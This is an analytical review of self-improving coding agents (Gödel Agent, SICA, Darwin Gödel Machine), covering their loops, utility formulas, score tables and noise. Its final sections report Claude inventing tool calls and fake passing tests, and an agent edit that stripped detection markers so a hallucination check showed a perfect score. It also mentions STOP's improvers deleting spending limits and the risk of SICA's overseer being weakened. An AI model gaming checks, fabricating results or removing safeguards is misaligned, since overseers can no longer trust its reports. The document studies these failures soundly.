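In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 can be combined as (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24. The agent's first solver sent the four numbers to a language model and asked for a solution with an explanation.

In one run, the agent tried six times to improve this solver and failed each time. It then replaced the call to the language model with an ordinary search program, which raised accuracy to 100%. The program picks two of the numbers, combines them, puts the result back with the others and repeats until one number is left. There are at most 9,216 ways to do this for four numbers, so a computer can try them all almost instantly.

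This was a real improvement at the task, since the puzzle is a search problem and language models are poor at trying thousands of combinations. The agent also had to abandon its original approach, which it could not have done if it were limited to rewording prompts. But the 100% depends on what the checker accepts. For the solution above, the printed program would return the text `(10 - 4) (13 - 9) (4 * 6) 24`, which is a list of steps rather than the single expression specified in the original prompt.

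The agent attempted something similar on MGSM and it should have failed badly. By the sixth round of one run, it had written a solver that makes no call to a language model. The solver extracts the numbers from the question and then looks for certain English words:

```python
if "sum" in text or "total" in text:          result = sum(numbers)
elif "difference" in text or "less" in text:  result = numbers[0] - numbers[1]
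elif "product" in text or "times" in text:    result = numbers[0] * numbers[1]
else:                                         result = 0
```

MGSM's questions are mostly in languages other than English, so the solver would usually find none of these words and answer 0 without raising an error. The same solver also hides its own exceptions. By round 14 the agent had gone back to asking GPT-3.5, so a later edit undid the mistake, as in most of the 100 runs. The wording of its code then became stranger. A comment in the solver from round 20 contains the phrase "rabbit-proof syntax tactline", and the prompt in the same function is almost as unclear.

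In several other runs on the Game of 24, the agent kept using the language model. The largest gains came from checking answers with code, which added over 10%, and from retrying with information from earlier attempts, which added over 15%. The agent also edited its improvement function to collect fuller error reports, test changes in parallel and keep better logs, and it removed redundant code.

Yin and colleagues also started the agent from solvers of different quality, including one deliberately prompted to answer in the wrong format. Weaker starting solvers improved more but took longer, and none ended up better than Tree of Thoughts, a method in which the model explores and judges partial solutions. The project page lists an overall rise from 4% to 78%, so the 100% comes from the run that switched to search.

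### Reruns with smaller models

Two other groups have run Gödel Agent with small models, and neither repeated the 100-run test. Kakade, Srivastava and Karande (2026), in *POLARIS*, used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, on two graphics processors with 32 gigabytes of memory each. Their runs kept running out of memory before the planned ten hours were up. The agent's history was the main cause. It holds 20 practice questions with the model's answers, plus the last ten steps of the improvement process, and it makes the prompt longer after every round. (Yin and colleagues had already named the growing history as their main expense.)

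Kakade and colleagues then shortened the history, but keeping the five most recent tool messages still exhausted the memory in every run. Keeping three made this failure less common, but the agent repeated the same actions, made up tool calls and achieved no stable improvement. The error handler is little help here because it relies on the model learning from recent mistakes, and the model can't learn from messages that have dropped out of the history.

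Their own system, POLARIS, prompts the model for small patches instead of large rewrites. It checks that each patched solver runs and allows up to three more attempts if the solver does not run, but it does not check the score before accepting a patch. In the paper's example of an edit on MGSM, the solver prompts the model to validate each step of its reasoning and adds a note when a step is wrong. The notes never change the final answer, so the extra model calls take time but cannot correct any answers.

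In *From Frontier to Frugal*, Akbar, Qu and colleagues at Amazon ran the original Gödel Agent code with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, as both editor and solver. Accuracy rose from 77.1% to 79.7% on MMLU and from 75.3% to 76.6% on MGSM. If the tests had 800 questions, as in the original experiment, the MGSM gain could be due to chance. Before any self-editing, Qwen3-4B already scored 11 points higher on MGSM than the best GPT-3.5 solver Gödel Agent had found. Akbar and colleagues suggest that this higher starting score partly explains the smaller gain.

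The goal prompt also needed an instruction to continue in every cycle until the maximum number of rounds, and never to conclude that no improvements are needed, because small models tended to stop early when the score looked satisfactory. Calling `evolve` again is one of the actions the model can choose, so improvement ends without any faulty edit if the model doesn't choose it.

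## Early 2025: a coding agent edits its own repository fifteen times

The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) works on its own Python repository as it would on any other programming project, by finding a weakness, adding a feature and testing it. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) ran 15 rounds of this for about $7,000 in model fees, and the agent's score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%. Unlike Gödel Agent, which patched a running process and answered mathematics and reading questions, SICA changes files on disk and is tested on programming, the same skill it uses to edit itself.

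### How a round works

The starting agent can open, close and overwrite files, run shell commands and use a calculator. A main agent reads the task and passes the work to sub-agents for coding, problem solving and reasoning, which report back when they finish. Most of them call Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the reasoning agent calls OpenAI's o3-mini. The loop around the agent is short:

```
for i = 0 to 14:
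    test version i on all benchmarks and store the results
    editor = the version with the highest utility so far
    version i+1 = the result of the editor working on its own code
```

The editor can also read the archive of earlier versions and their results. If version 7 performs worse than version 6, version 6 also makes the next edit, and version 7 stays in the archive as an example of what not to do. STOP kept only one improver at a time, so it could not go back to an earlier one.

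The paper includes the log of one round, which took about ten minutes and cost a little over $6. Other rounds took around an hour. A sub-agent compared earlier versions, looked at the problems they did best and worst on, and recommended adding a tool for summarising changes to files. A coding sub-agent wrote the tool and its tests, then fixed one test that failed because the test itself was wrong. A second coding sub-agent checked the work independently. It tried a command, apparently to run the whole agent, that failed after two minutes. It then tested the new tool alone, which passed in half a second. The round ended there, so the complete new version was not properly tested until the benchmark run.

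### A utility that counts speed and cost

The best version is the one with the highest utility. For a single problem the formula is

```
U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)
```

Any cost above $10 counts as $10. After 300 seconds, SICA cancels the attempt and halves U, so work done before the timeout still gets partial credit.

An agent that solves a task for $2 in two minutes gets a utility of 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.85. If it fails at the same cost and speed, it gets 0.35. If it solves the task for $4 but runs into the time limit, it gets (0.5 + 0.15 + 0) / 2 ≈ 0.33, slightly less than for the quick failure.

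As written, the formula also gives almost 0.5 to an agent that immediately returns an empty answer. The starting agent solved 17% of its SWE-bench tasks. If those tasks took only as much money and time as its average problem, its utility on them was about 0.43, so it would have scored higher by giving up immediately. Easier benchmarks kept its overall utility above 0.5. There is no sign that SICA exploited this flaw in the formula, since every version spent more than 100 seconds on the average problem.

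### The overseer

A second model, the overseer, monitors the agent in parallel. By default it runs every 30 seconds and reads a condensed record of which sub-agents are running, what they have written and which tools they have used. It can insert a message into a running agent's input or, if the agent ignores the warning, cancel it. It must then tell the agent that delegated the work why it intervened. In the paper's sample judgement, a coding sub-agent is stuck in a loop trying to install a program, so the overseer cancels it and suggests starting another with clearer instructions.

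One line of the overseer's prompt is specific to self-editing. If an agent working on its own code tests a tool through its own running program, the overseer must intervene and tell it to launch the new version separately or write a test script. Otherwise the agent would be testing the old version of the tool, as in the earlier example of the corrected `edit_file` function.

The overseer is part of the code that SICA can rewrite, so an edit could weaken it, much as STOP's improvers removed their spending limits. The overseer does not appear in the published descriptions of the first 14 edits.

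### Sixteen versions

Scores are in percent. The last column estimates each version's utility, which the paper does not list. The estimate uses the formula with the version's average cost and time, gives the four benchmarks equal weight and leaves out the timeout penalty.

| Version | Main change | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | Finding symbols | Estimated utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
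| 0 | Starting agent | 17 | 65 | 35 | 0.593 |
| 1 | Tool that picks a way to edit each file | 14 | 62 | 32 | 0.598 |
| 2 | Quicker overwriting | 17 | 58 | 31 | 0.560 |
| 3 | Edits that list only the changed lines | 22 | 64 | 33 | 0.600 |
| 4 | Simpler tests for the edit checker | 38 | 54 | 31 | 0.573 |
| 5 | Summaries of relevant code | 30 | 59 | 31 | 0.595 |
| 6 | Clean-up of input to the edit tool | 37 | 64 | 31 | 0.618 |
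| 7 | Tracking of file contents to verify edits | 33 | 58 | 35 | 0.606 |
| 8 | Shorter reports of edits | 27 | 64 | 33 | 0.613 |
| 9 | Symbol finder that parses the code | 47 | 61 | 40 | 0.639 |
| 10 | Separate route for file-editing tasks | 46 | 66 | 41 | 0.667 |
| 11 | Special handling of files over 100 KB | 44 | 70 | 43 | 0.643 |
| 12 | Text search added to the symbol finder | 44 | 64 | 38 | 0.670 |
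| 13 | Still shorter reports of edits | 27 | 61 | 40 | 0.632 |
| 14 | Symbol finder parses only relevant code | 53 | 67 | 34 | 0.657 |
| 15 | (no description) | 51 | 71 | 40 | 0.678 |

Between consecutive versions, the SWE-bench score rose six times, fell eight times and stayed level once, though consecutive versions are not always parent and child. Version 4 scored 38% to version 3's 22%, but it was slower and cost $2.70 per problem instead of $1.84. Its estimated utility is lower, so version 3 probably made the edit that produced version 5. If so, version 5 improved on its parent, even though its score of 30% was lower than version 4's.

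The table's largest rise, from 27% to 53% at version 14, overstates the effect of the edit for the same reason. Version 13 had done badly, so the parent was probably version 12 (44%) or version 10 (46%). If so, the edit added seven to nine points, and the rest of the rise came from returning to an earlier version.

Between six and eight of the 15 edits raised the SWE-bench score relative to the version that probably made them. The number depends on how the four benchmarks are weighted. With equal weights, version 12 ranks ahead of version 14, so version 14, which has the headline score, would not have made the next edit. If only the two public benchmarks counted, version 14 would be narrowly ahead.

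None of the 16 versions seems to have crashed or lost the ability to edit files. The lowest SWE-bench score was 14%, and every version scored at least 82% on a separate file-editing test, which a version unable to edit files would have failed.

### Which falls exceed the noise

After the edit that produced version 13, the agent's score fell 17 points, from 44% to 27%, with 50 tasks in each test. The standard error of that difference is about 9.4 points, so the fall was 1.8 standard errors, not quite enough to rule out chance by the usual threshold.

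The formula overstates the noise here, because every version took the same 50 tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and randomness setting ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The standard deviation between identical runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. On 50 tasks, the median would be about 4.7 points, and the standard deviation of the difference between two runs would be about 6.7. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) found that the variance between repeated runs was about a third of what the formula predicts, which would reduce the formula's 9.4 points to about 5.5.

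By these measures, the fall at version 13 is 2.5 to 3 times the noise. Because it is the largest of several falls, this comparison overstates its significance, but it was probably a real regression. The edit was meant to save tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, by showing the model less of the code around each change. Average token use rose instead, from 0.26 to 0.29 million per problem. The model may have had to look up what the shorter reports left out, though the paper does not investigate this.

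None of the other falls stands out. The next largest, measured against a probable parent, is the ten-point fall from version 6 to version 8. The 16-point rise at version 4 is suspicious because its listed edit only simplified some tests, which shouldn't help the agent fix bugs in other projects. Either the description is incomplete or much of the rise was luck.

Small chance differences between runs can decide whether an agent solves a task. Bjarnason and colleagues show two runs of one model on the same task from Django, a web framework, with the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. The first 93 tokens were identical. One run then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and solved the task.

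With one run of 50 tasks per version, a test would reliably detect an edit's effect only if the score changed by at least about 19 points, based on the median figure from Bjarnason and colleagues. Detecting a ten-point change would take four runs of each version, and detecting a five-point change would take 15. SICA's table can therefore support the claim that the agent improved a great deal overall, but we can't tell from it which edits were responsible.

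The 53% is also the best of 16 scores. Versions 9 to 15, excluding 13, average 47.5%. If those six were equally good, the best of them would still score about 53% by chance. The first three versions scored 17%, 14% and 17%, so "from about 16% to the high forties" is a safer description of the gain. All these scores come from the same 50 tasks, and the score on the full benchmark could easily be ten points higher or lower.

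The table also has scores of 17%, 33%, 47% and 53%. If each of the 50 tasks were marked right or wrong once, each would be worth 2 percentage points and every score would be even. Some tasks must have dropped out of the count, earned partial credit or run more than once.

### Where the gain came from

The starting agent could change a file only by writing out the whole file again. A 1,000-line file might come to 10,000 tokens, which at 50 tokens a second would take 200 of the 300 seconds allowed. An edit that lists only the changed lines takes a second or two. Robeyns and colleagues say that much of the early improvement came from faster, cheaper editing, and that the five-minute limit may have kept the first scores below what the model could otherwise achieve. A copy of the project's README in Ecosyste.ms' *self_improving_coding_agent* describes the starting agent as one that "can just about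 perform the meta-improvement task".

So part of the rise from 17% came from fixing a handicap that the researchers had built in. The agent still had to identify the problem and write the tools, which is real self-improvement, but a human-built scaffold with a decent edit tool would have started much higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) compares SICA's 53% with 78.3% for a later self-editing system. The later system used a different model and sample of tasks, so the gap is weak evidence of which method is better at self-editing.

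Scores on the other three benchmarks changed much less. LiveCodeBench, with 50 contest problems, went from 65% to 67% at version 14 and 71% at version 15, a gain within the noise. It had fallen as low as 54% at version 4, the version with the big jump on SWE-bench.

Finding symbols means locating where a program defines a given name and returning the file, line and column. Version 14 scored 34% on this task, one point below the starting agent. But the symbol finder added at version 9 seems to have helped, since the average rose from 32% over versions 0 to 8 to 39% from version 9 on. Robeyns and colleagues blame the low scores on poor test data, such as names that belonged to outside libraries that were not installed.

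In the file-editing test, the agent had to turn one version of a file into the next version in the project's history. The score started at 82% and averaged 89% both before and after version 9. SICA had written this test and the symbol test at the researchers' request.

### Mathematics and science questions

Robeyns and colleagues also ran the loop on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, and on GPQA Diamond, a hard subset of the graduate-level science questions used to test Gödel Agent. The o3-mini model alone, at high reasoning effort, scored 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA. SICA, which could pass any question to o3-mini, averaged 76% across the two benchmarks. SICA added several components to itself, including a calculator for symbolic algebra, a geometry specialist and an independent checker, but these had little effect on its score.

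In the logs, the main agent often handed the question to the reasoning agent and did little else. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that components meant to make the system reason more carefully, such as those added in rounds 4 and 6, interrupted the reasoning that o3-mini had learned in training. They did not test this by removing the components. If SICA called o3-mini at a lower reasoning effort than the 87% and 79% scores required, that would also explain part of why it did worse than o3-mini alone.

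SICA's utility function also gives it little reason to check its work. The paper includes the log of one mathematics problem in which a reasoning agent suggested a method, a second sub-agent worked out an answer, and a third wrote a program to verify it. The program's result differed from the answer, so the main agent asked another reasoning agent, which agreed with the program's result. This took 134 seconds and cost $0.71. Sending the question to the reasoning agent and accepting its reply might take 25 seconds and cost five cents. Under the formula, the longer procedure is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than about 20 percentage points.

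### Failed ideas and a failed rerun

Robeyns and colleagues found it hard to get the agent to propose new, feasible and interesting ideas. A bad idea led to a long editing session and then an even more expensive benchmark run. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, criticise this fixed sequence of editing and then benchmarking, because a new version that has failed nine tasks in a row still goes on to the next one while better versions wait.

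Early ideas also shaped later ones. Ten of the 14 described edits, including the first, concern file editing. Poor early ideas, such as a fixation on caching open files, often made later ones worse, and Robeyns and colleagues warn that runs of the whole loop may therefore differ a lot. The detailed results come from a single 15-round run, so they do not show how much runs vary. The README on Ecosyste.ms still lists reducing this variance as future work.

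Always having the best version make the next edit may add to the problem, since a lucky score can keep one line of ideas going for several rounds. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers later tested a similar rule against a more varied choice of parents. When Wang and colleagues ran SICA as a comparison for their own system, SICA "encountered repeated errors" after using 45% of its computing budget, although none of the 16 versions in the original run had broken down.

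## Mid-2025: the Darwin Gödel Machine tests a copy before keeping it

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent edits a copy of its own code, and the copy joins an archive of versions only if it still runs and can still edit a codebase. In the main experiment, about half of the copies failed this test. The best copy that passed solved 50% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it was given, up from 20% for the starting agent. Zhang and colleagues released the system in May 2025, a month after SICA, and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. SICA always had its best version make the next edit, whereas almost any version in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive can make it.

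### How a round works

The starting agent resembles SICA's. It has one tool for shell commands and another that shows or overwrites whole files, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chooses between them at each step. The loop around it is again short:

```
archive = { starting agent }
repeat 80 times:
    parent  = weighted random draw from the archive
    request = o1 reads one of the parent's failures and proposes one feature
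    child   = the parent adds that feature to a copy of its own code
    test the child on 10 tasks
    if the child runs and can still edit code:
        test it on 50 more tasks and add it to the archive
```

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 diagnoses the parent's failures. It receives the parent's source code, the log of a task the parent failed, the patch the parent wrote, and the official tests with their results. It is prompted to propose one improvement that would help on any project, written like a GitHub issue. The parent then works on this issue in its own code, as it would on an issue in any other project. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available, but they see no fundamental reason why the agent could not do its own diagnosis.

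The agent can't see the official tests while it solves a task, but o1 can when it proposes changes to the agent's code. A proposal could therefore put the answer to a particular task into that code. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

Since the edit goes into a copy, a crash wastes only one round. Every version runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with a strict time limit, so a copy stuck in a loop cannot hold up the experiment for long.

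Testing is the main expense. Sixty SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so rejecting a broken child after ten tasks costs at most about $58. A child that solves more than 40% of the 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive is tested on another 140 tasks. All ten tasks in the first test and 153 of the full 200 come from Django, so a score mostly measures how well a version fixes Django. The other 47 come from Sphinx, a documentation tool, and Astropy, an astronomy library.

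### Choosing a parent

The draw favours versions with a high score and few working children. For a version with score α, between 0 and 1, and n working children, the formula is

```
weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (α − 0.5)))  ×  1 / (1 + n)
```

A version's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor rises with the score along an S-shaped curve and equals 0.5 at a score of 50%. The second factor halves the weight after one working child and cuts it to a third after two.

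Suppose the archive holds three versions:

| Version | Score | Working children | First factor | Second factor | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 3 | 0.047 | 1/4 | 0.012 | 3% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 1 | 0.269 | 71% |
| C | 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 1/5 | 0.100 | 26% |

If only the score counted, SICA's rule would pick C every time. The Darwin Gödel Machine is nearly three times as likely to pick B as C, because B has no children yet and nobody knows how they would perform. It excludes versions with a perfect score from the draw, but every other version has a nonzero weight, so even A gets picked occasionally.

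Broken children don't count towards n. If B's next five children all crash, B keeps its 71%. This protects a good version from a run of bad luck, but it can waste many rounds on a version that is hard to edit without breaking it. Wang and colleagues later replaced the rule and reported better results with less computing time.

### What the agent could not change

The child can rewrite its prompts, tools and control loop, but it cannot change the archive or the selection rule. An edit therefore cannot delete the archive or make the agent that wrote it the only possible parent. In STOP, by contrast, the spending limits disappeared because they were part of the code that the improver rewrote.

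Zhang and colleagues kept the loop and its selection rule fixed to save money. One run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks and costs about $22,000. A single benchmark test can show whether a new tool helps, but judging a new selection rule takes many rounds of editing, so a search for better rules would need many runs. They note that a coding agent could in principle edit the loop, since it is ordinary code, and leave this for future work.

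### Half of the children could not edit

On SWE-bench, 41 of 80 children (51.3%) kept basic editing ability. Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of the system, and in each of them only 26 of 80 children (32.5%) did.

One reduced version had no archive. The most recent child that could still edit code always became the next parent, even if it scored far below its parent, so the system could not go back to a better version. The other reduced version kept the archive and the weighted draw, but the starting agent made every edit, rewriting copies of its descendants without using the tools they had gained.

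This second comparison is the closest thing in the experiment to a direct test of self-editing skill. Zhang and colleagues assume that better coders are also better at editing themselves. If so, the improved versions should break their children less often than the starting agent does, and the share of working children did rise by 19 percentage points once the descendants did their own editing. If the children were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 70 experiments. They aren't independent, since one weak parent can have several broken children, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

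Zhang and colleagues do not report what broke the other 39 children. Their figure includes both versions that crash and versions that run but can no longer edit. They also don't give the exact pass mark for the ten-task test. If it were one solved task, a version as good as the starting agent would fail by chance about one time in nine (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), so some of the 39 might not have been broken. Their code repository links to all the model output from the experiments, so other researchers could sort the failures by cause.

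The instructions to o1 offer some clues, since they include warnings that presumably come from earlier failures. One is never to use Python's `while True`, which repeats until something stops it, because the agent may get stuck and stop responding. For Polyglot, o1 receives a long warning about tool descriptions, the structured text that tells a model which inputs a tool accepts. A typical mistake looks like this:

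```python
"properties": {
    "path": {"type": "string"},
    "required": ["path"]          # belongs one level further out
}
```

The tool's code may be perfect, but the company that serves the model can reject a request that contains a malformed description. The agent would then fail at its first call to the model, before it had read a single file. The same warning forbids two fields that set the minimum and maximum length of a list. The best SWE-bench agent has both fields in its file viewer and worked well with Claude, so an edit that is harmless with one model may break the agent with another. (That agent also ran with o3-mini in a later test, so the two fields aren't always fatal.)

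SICA used the same Claude model, and its starting agent also had to overwrite whole files, yet none of its 15 edits seems to have broken it. If each edit had a 49% chance of breaking the agent, 15 working versions in a row would occur about once in 22,000 attempts, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. SICA may have done better because a second sub-agent checked the first one's work and an overseer could step in when an agent got stuck. Its published table may also leave out failed attempts.

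### Scores with and without each part

On SWE-bench, the best version scored 50.0%, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. OpenHands, then the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks with the same Claude model. Eighty rounds of editing brought a very simple agent to about the level of a good human-built one, but left it below the best commercial agents.

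On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search. Zhang and colleagues then ran the starting agent and the best version on the whole benchmark, where they scored 14.2% and 30.7%. The starting agent did about equally well on both sets of tasks, so the gain probably shrank from 24 points to 16.5 because the search had picked the version that did best on the 50 tasks. They did not repeat this check for SWE-bench, where the 50.0% score may be somewhat too high for the same reason.

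The next table compares the full system with the two reduced versions and a third that always picks the best version as parent, as SICA does. The Polyglot scores are for the 50 tasks, so the comparable figure is 38.0%.

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks | Working children on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| No archive, latest version edits | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
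| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Best version is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | not reported |

Without the archive, the agent hardly improved on SWE-bench and did not improve at all on Polyglot. A working but mediocre child replaces its parent and makes worse edits than the parent would have, and the system cannot return to the parent.

The other two differences are smaller, and on Polyglot they amount to four or five tasks out of 50. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, and it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A gap of eight to ten points is therefore probably not luck, and the versions rank in the same order on both benchmarks. However, three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, and there are no repeated runs of the reduced versions to compare.

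The systems also ran for the same number of rounds on different budgets. The full system cost about $22,000 on SWE-bench, and the first two reduced versions cost about $10,000 each. Much of the difference probably comes from the longer tests that working children take, since 41 children at $350 each cost over $14,000. Nobody tested the reduced versions with twice as many rounds, but Zhang and colleagues report that progress with the fixed editor slowed quickly after the early rounds, which suggests that more rounds wouldn't have helped much.

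### Six edits and two drops

The best SWE-bench agent is six edits away from the starting agent:

1. If a patch is empty or changes only test files, try again, up to three times in total.
2. View selected lines of a file instead of the whole file.
3. Replace one exact passage of text instead of overwriting the file.
4. When the conversation gets too long for the model, summarise the older part.
5. Write up to three candidate patches, run the project's tests on each and keep the best one.
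6. Show the model its earlier candidates and their test results before it writes the next one.

The second and third edits repair the same handicap that SICA started with. The fifth gives the agent extra attempts at each task, much as STOP's improvers learned to use more of their budget. SICA's utility penalized spending and time, but the Darwin Gödel Machine scores agents only on solved tasks, so an agent that solves a few more tasks at three times the cost scores higher. Zhang and colleagues confirm that the better agents cost more to run, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

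Two of the six steps, at iterations 4 and 56, lowered the score. In each case, a later descendant scored higher than every version before it.

The formula explains how such a version can be selected. Suppose a parent scores 40.5% and already has five working children, and a new child scores 35%. The child's weight is 0.182 and the parent's is 0.279 / 6 ≈ 0.046, so the child is about four times as likely as the parent to make the next edit.

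Zhang and colleagues present the drops as a reason to keep weaker versions, but the drops may also have been partly bad luck in testing. When a version solves 35% of 60 tasks, its score has a standard error of about 6 points. A parent chosen for its high score has often been lucky, so an equally good child will tend to score lower. The archive helps in either case, because a version that does badly on one test can still be used as a parent later.

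The third edit had an earlier rival. Zhang and colleagues compare two children, which they number 6 and 24, whose task was to make editing more precise. Version 6 kept the old tool and added modes for changing single lines or words. Version 24 replaced it with a command that swaps one exact passage for another. Version 6 scored 23.3% and version 24 scored 40.5%. (The two feature requests appear to be printed under each other's headings in the paper.)

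Version 6's code shows some likely reasons for its lower score. Its word mode replaces every occurrence of the old text, so an attempt to change one `42` to `100` also changes every other 42 in the file. Version 24's tool refuses to act unless the passage occurs exactly once. Version 6 also compares the first and last three lines of a file before and after an edit and cancels the edit if they differ too much, which could block a correct change near the top of a file. But these differences may not explain the whole gap, because version 24 already had the first two edits in the list above, while version 6 started from the original file tool.

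Some edits in the winning line are wrong and survived anyway. The best Polyglot agent has a command that inserts text at a given line. One edit set out to correct it:

```python
lines.insert(insert_line - 1, new_text)    # before: text lands on the requested line
lines.insert(insert_line, new_text)        # after: text lands one line lower
```

The tool still reports that it inserted the text at the requested line. It also can no longer insert text above line 1, where a missing import often has to go. The agent miscounts passed tests too. For some languages it counts how often the letters "ok" appear in the output, so a test reported as "not ok" counts as both a failure and a pass. This version still got the highest score despite both mistakes, since the agent had other ways to edit files and mostly relied on whether the tests succeeded as a whole.

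### Do the improvements carry over?

Zhang and colleagues tested the best agents with other models and on the other benchmark, without further editing.

| Agent's edits come from | Test | Model | Starting agent | Best agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% | 14.7 |
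| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% | 4.5 |

The edits made for SWE-bench carried over well to a newer model and another benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet the agent reached 59.5%, more than it had scored with the model it was built around. The starting agent did no better with Claude 3.7 than with Claude 3.5, which suggests that its crude tools were limiting the model. On Polyglot, the agent evolved on SWE-bench came within two points of the one evolved on Polyglot itself.

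Zhang and colleagues take the Polyglot edits' two results with Claude as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but the gains of 1.3 and 1.2 points are about three tasks each on a benchmark of 225. The standard error of each score is about 3 points, so the true gain could easily be zero. The gain of 4.5 points on SWE-bench is also about the size of the noise.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.0% of Polyglot in the unedited scaffold, more than the 30.7% o3-mini solved after 80 rounds of improvements. As with Gödel Agent, switching models raised the score more than rewriting the code around the model. The edits seem to have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that Claude did not share.

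The Polyglot experiment also makes it harder to rely on the system's central assumption that better coding agents are better at editing themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the self-edits, while o3-mini solved the tasks, which sped up the rounds and avoided Claude's usage limits. A higher Polyglot score shows that o3-mini solves more problems with the new scaffold, but it is weaker evidence that Claude, using the same scaffold, has become better at editing it.

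In another test, the search scored agents only on Polyglot's Python tasks. The resulting agent did slightly better on Python than the one evolved on all languages and worse on the other languages, where it still clearly beat the starting agent and Aider. This is good evidence that the edits weren't tricks for particular tasks, though the exercises in the other languages were of the same kind.

### A perfect score without the evidence

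In long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes typed out a tool call and its result as ordinary text instead of making the call. In one example, it reported running six database tests and passing them all in 0.001 seconds, though no test had run. Sakana AI, which developed the system with university researchers, adds in its summary *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the invented log became part of the agent's input, so the agent later took it as proof that its code worked.

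Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to fix this. They replaced its usual score with a new one and ran it for 150 iterations. Each version worked on three SWE-bench tasks. On each task it earned one point if it didn't invent any tool use, and a second if it also actually used tools in every call to Claude. Its score was the average over the three tasks.

To detect invented tool calls, the scaffold wrote special markers into the record whenever a tool really ran. Claude saw these markers in its history and tended to copy them when it invented a call, so a marker in Claude's own text was a sign of an invented call. The agent could not see the checking code and had instructions to leave the markers alone.

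Version 96 scored an average of 1.67, which could mean two points on two tasks and one on the third. Its ancestors had first improved the records of tool use so that the scaffold could distinguish real calls from invented ones. They then tried several remedies, such as deleting an invented call from the model's text when no tool had run. Claude could still invent a result, but it would no longer read that result later and treat it as real. Zhang and colleagues consider this a legitimate partial solution.

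Version 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two edits. In simplified form, its second edit did this:

```python
record.append({TOOL_USED_MARKER: name})             # before
record.append({"tool_invocation": {"name": name}})  # after
```

The new record contains the same information in a tidier format, but without the markers. Claude no longer has any markers to copy, so the check finds none, however many results Claude invents, and the score wrongly indicates that the problem is gone.

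It isn't clear that Claude meant to cheat. A comment in the edit describes it as a switch from text markers to a structured format, a clean-up a programmer might make, and Claude could not see the checking code. STOP's improvers lost their spending limits in a similar way. But the edit went against an explicit instruction. Zhang and colleagues also saw this kind of score gaming more often when they did not hide the checking code, which suggests that at least some of the other cases depended on knowing how the check worked.

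Version 114 scored higher than version 96. The researchers found the problem because the archive records every edit, so they could read the change that had produced the perfect score. Sakana AI calls this case easy to detect and says that preventing such edits needs more work. Reading every edit is practical for a lineage of two, but in the main SWE-bench experiment reviewers had to cover 80 child agents, and a change that removes a safeguard can look like routine cleanup.

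## Late 2025 to 2026: choosing which version to edit next

SICA always has its highest-scoring version make the next edit, and the Darwin Gödel Machine chooses by a weighted random draw that favours high scorers. Both use a version's test score to predict how good its descendants will be. The prediction can be wrong because the score was partly luck, or because skill at fixing bugs in other projects differs from skill at improving one's own code. Two later systems keep the archive of versions but use it differently. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (October 2025) chooses a version by how well its descendants have done, while the Mendel Gödel Machine (2026) gives the chosen version more evidence to work from when it edits.

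### The best of forty equal versions

Suppose an archive holds 40 versions that all truly solve 40% of tasks, and each takes its own random test of 60 tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 60) ≈ 6.3 points. The highest of 40 such scores lies, on average, about 2.16 standard errors above the true rate:

```
40% + 2.16 × 6.3%  ≈  54%
```

The archive shows a gain of 14 points even though the edits have achieved nothing. If all the versions are tested on the same 60 tasks and the variance is only a third of what the formula gives, as the reruns in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* suggested, the best score still averages about 48%.

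Retesting the winner on 140 new tasks corrects this, because luck on the first 60 tasks does not carry over. The expected score on the new tasks is 40%. But the Darwin Gödel Machine's longer test adds the 140 new results to the original 60, and that keeps part of the error:

```
(60 × 54% + 140 × 40%) / 200  ≈  44%
```

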